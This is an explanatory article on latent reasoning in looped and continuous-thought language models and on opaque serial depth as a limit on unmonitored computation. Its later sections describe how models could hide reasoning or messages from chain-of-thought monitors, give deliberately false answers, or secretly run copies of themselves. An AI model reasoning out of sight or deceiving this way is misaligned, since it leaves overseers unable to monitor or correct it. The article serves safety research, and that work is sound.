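*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and use four loops. They were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens with an objective that also teaches them how many loops to use, and they matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. Based on controlled experiments, the paper attributes this advantage to better use of knowledge rather than more knowledge. These comparisons with larger models don't show whether loops can replace a written chain. The looped model by Fan, Svete and Lee is better evidence on that question because it was compared with written chains and came within a point of them.

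Higher accuracy with more loops does not prove that each loop performs another reasoning step. Shalev Merin found that Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on GSM8K when answering directly rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Nearly all of the gain came with the second loop, which also helped on benchmarks without arithmetic.

### Do continuous thoughts carry out the steps?

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, looked inside small CODI models trained on a task with known intermediate values. The model reads a list of numbers from 1 to 49 and updates a state:

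s₁ = x₁, s_t = s_(t−1)·x_t + 1 (mod 50).

For the inputs 4, 7 and 6, the states are 4, 29 and 25. This is a two-hop problem, and 29 is the sub-answer. The model had three layers and six continuous thoughts.

On two-hop problems, the sub-answer was readable at all six thoughts. To find out where the model used it, Liang and Pan paired problems with the same last input but different sub-answers, then replaced a state in one with the corresponding state from the other.

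| State replaced at | Answer changes to the other problem's |
|---|---|
| Marker before the thoughts | 90% |
| Thought 1 | 80% |
| Thought 2 | 72% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% |
| Thought 6 | 0% |

The late thoughts still contained the sub-answer, but changing it there had no effect. The last input went directly to the position that produces the answer, where the model combined it with the sub-answer.

The effect at the marker shows that the model had worked out the sub-answer in its first pass, before feeding anything back. The thoughts then kept the value available. Blocking the answer position from attending to the thoughts and their two markers cut accuracy to 3.8%, while leaving only the second thought visible restored it to 97%. So the model relies on its thoughts in two-hop problems, but it doesn't need their extra depth to find the sub-answer.

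Three-hop problems give better evidence that the model reasons in sequence. The sub-answer s₂ was readable in the early thoughts and s₃ near the end marker, and patching confirmed that the model used them at roughly those points. Most training runs showed this order, though some showed only s₃.

In problems with four or more hops, only the last sub-answer, or sometimes the last two, remained readable, even with 31 hops. For example, in a five-hop problem, s₄ appeared in the early thoughts and s₅ towards the end, but s₂ and s₃ did not appear. Neither varying the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 nor using up to seven layers reliably brought the missing steps back.

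The model may still have done the work even though the values are missing, because it can merge updates before computing the state, as it can merge rules in the puzzle. Multiplying by 7 and adding 1, then multiplying by 6 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 42 and adding 7. Liang and Pan probed only for inputs and states, so they would have missed such combined updates. They also found that every state of a five-hop problem was readable at the input positions of an ordinary three-layer model trained only on answers. Three layers can't compute that many states one after another, so that model must have done some steps in parallel.

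### When the past can be forgotten

Liang and Pan argue that the steps are missing because many of these problems are compressible, meaning that later updates erase information about earlier ones. For example, if the next input is 10, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns the earlier states 3 and 8 both into 31 (modulo 50). Just five results are possible, so the model needs only the earlier state's remainder after division by 5.

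An update with input x merges states in groups of d, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and the modulus. If d is 1, every state leads to a different result, so the update erases nothing. With modulus 50, this holds for 20 of the 49 possible inputs, so the chance that k updates in a row erase nothing is (20/49)^k, or about 7% for three updates. The answer usually depends on the last few inputs and a reduced summary of the earlier ones, so a model can do fairly well by concentrating on the last sub-answers.

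When the modulus is prime, no allowed input shares a factor with it, so every update keeps different states distinct and the answer depends on the whole history. In this setting, the late sub-answers disappeared from CODI's thoughts and its accuracy collapsed. The table shows accuracy averaged over all list lengths up to 32 tokens. The primes are 41, 43 and 47.

| Modulus | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 |
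|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 100% | 100% | 29% | 97% | 100% | 94% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CODI | 9% | 66% | 9% | 34% | 67% | 17% | 8% | 91% | 20% | 44% |
| Direct answer | 5% | 36% | 5% | 18% | 40% | 6% | 2% | 46% | 9% | 26% |

The differences among the other moduli also fit this account. For modulus 46, almost half of the inputs are even, but these merge states only in pairs. Only an input of 23 erases the remainder after division by 23, so the problem is almost as hard to compress as one with a prime modulus. For modulus 48, many inputs share small factors with the modulus and quickly erase most of the information about earlier inputs, and CODI scored 91%. This account doesn't explain why the written chain failed at modulus 43, since that model could write down every state.

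To test the idea outside modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan used libraries of eight random functions on 50 states, where each function either merged states or only rearranged them. On five-hop problems, all the steps were readable when every function merged states. Only the late steps were readable when the library was mixed, and no reliable sequence appeared when every function rearranged states. But on problems with two to four hops, the steps were readable even when no function erased information. In modular arithmetic with modulus 41, the sequence was already unreadable at two hops. Information loss therefore can't be the only factor, and Liang and Pan conclude that the turning point also depends on the size of the model, the amount of training and the difficulty of the task.

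The TC0 bound doesn't explain the collapse at prime moduli. The groups in the arithmetic task are solvable for every modulus, so some model with a fixed number of layers could handle lists of any length. CODI's extra passes allow a longer calculation, but training did not teach these models to use them that way.

### How much unread computation a design allows

Opaque serial depth measures what a design permits, whether or not the model makes use of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that a model with L layers, hidden states of D numbers, T tokens in total and T_cot continuous thoughts has a depth of at most

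O(L·T_cot·(log T + log D)),

if people can't read the thoughts. The number of thoughts multiplies the depth of a pass. With a thousand thoughts, the bound of 11,662 operations for Gemma 3 27B would grow to over 11 million.

In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more specific rule for what counts as readable. An output counts as readable only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires that:

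- The model first learned to produce this output by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible values have not grown to include new tokens or vectors without such a meaning.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its hidden states.
- Training does not send gradients back through the output.

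Redwood then measures the longest path between such outputs in a circuit with at most 10²⁶ gates, where each gate can apply any function to two 32-bit values. Because each of these gates can do more, the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954.

The table combines the two analyses, with depth given in multiples of a single forward pass.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Written chain, of any length | 1 |
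| Chain internalized by training | 1 |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | 1 |
| All layers looped k times per token | k |
| Continuous thoughts | grows with the number of thoughts |
| Chain in newly invented tokens | grows with the number of tokens |
| Stored hidden states that later queries read and rewrite | no fixed limit |

Text diffusion revises many tokens at once over several rounds instead of writing them in order. Redwood counts newly invented tokens as opaque, even though each carries only a few bits, because they have no established meaning. Some recurrent layers, such as those in the Mamba architecture, pass a hidden state from token to token, but a circuit can compute the same result in parallel, so the depth rises only moderately.

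No open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000 on Redwood's scale. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Redwood expects it to double every three to four years if current trends continue, whereas running the same layers twice would double it immediately.

The measure has known flaws. More than 12,000 of the operations it counts in DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from repeatedly rescaling groups of 16 numbers without learned parameters, a calculation that can hardly hide any reasoning. The measure can also understate the potential for hidden reasoning, because it barely distinguishes one deeply recurrent model from a whole group of them that exchange hidden states. It is designed to leave out whether a chain has become garbled in training, so that developers can calculate the depth before they train a model. People may therefore be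 unable to follow text that is "rooted in natural language", since the phrase describes where the text came from.

### When loops share a cache

A looped model's depth can also grow with the length of its text. Normally, a new token in each loop attends to the states that earlier tokens stored in that same loop, so a model with ten loops has no path longer than ten loops.

Huginn can save memory by storing fewer sets of states than it has loops. Suppose it runs ten loops but has room for only five sets:

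1. The first token stores its states from loops 1 to 5 in slots 1 to 5.
2. In loop 6, it overwrites slot 1.
3. The next token begins loop 1, reads slot 1, and finds a state that has already gone through several loops.
4. It builds on that state until its own loop 6, then overwrites its slot 1, which the third token reads in turn.

Each token can add about five loops to the path. After a thousand tokens, the path could be about five thousand loops long, even though no token went through more than ten. Information now moves from late computation back to early computation without passing through a word. The model still has to write tokens to get more computation, but those tokens could be arbitrary filler.

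A limit on loops per token therefore doesn't establish how much a model can compute without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but did not specify whether this means the depth for one token or for a whole response. On long random sequences of simple operations, with no written reasoning, Astra handled roughly three times as many steps as the other OpenAI models tested. Hidden recurrence could produce this difference, but so could better training in using parallel shortcuts. Redwood Research notes that Astra's chain of thought is also much harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, and considers the cause unclear.

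### Must long reasoning be readable?

Korbak and colleagues argue that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought has a chance to notice a harmful plan if the plan takes long reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, later layers can pass information back to earlier ones only through written tokens, so long reasoning has to go through those tokens. Models learn to write by imitating people, so the words should mean roughly what people take them to mean.

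A transformer's limited depth per pass is the architectural reason it has to write out long reasoning in words. Continuous thoughts remove that reason because they give information another route from the top layers back to the bottom. Loops weaken it in proportion to their number, and shared caches or stored hidden states can remove the depth limit altogether. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning could also disappear without any new architecture, through changes in what reinforcement learning rewards.

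Hidden reasoning can be partly readable. Numbers can be decoded from CODI's thoughts, and Google DeepMind reports that it can often interpret the hidden states its DiffusionGemma model passes between rounds. Redwood doubts that such methods can replace a readable chain and expects them to work less well as models grow. Another reason for caution is that the value Liang and Pan read from the last thoughts was correct but no longer affected the answer.

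Even in an ordinary transformer, the text can be necessary for the calculation and still mislead a reader. A long calculation has to pass some information through the tokens, but the model can leave out any step it can do within a single pass. It could also hide information in its choice of words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in theory hide undetectable messages, and they expect that enough fine-tuning would teach a model to do so. The evidence so far is more reassuring, since models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when tested on tasks they could only do well with a chain of thought.

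Short reasoning doesn't need any text. A model can decide to give a false answer in a single pass if the decision takes only a few dependent steps, and the pass may also have room for many steps that run in parallel. Redwood accepts that models can do some harm without long hidden reasoning. It hopes that the most dangerous projects, such as secretly running copies of a model inside a company, require a plan that the model has to develop and revise over many steps. For those projects, low opaque serial depth makes it likely that some of the planning appears in the text, though a monitor still has to recognise it.
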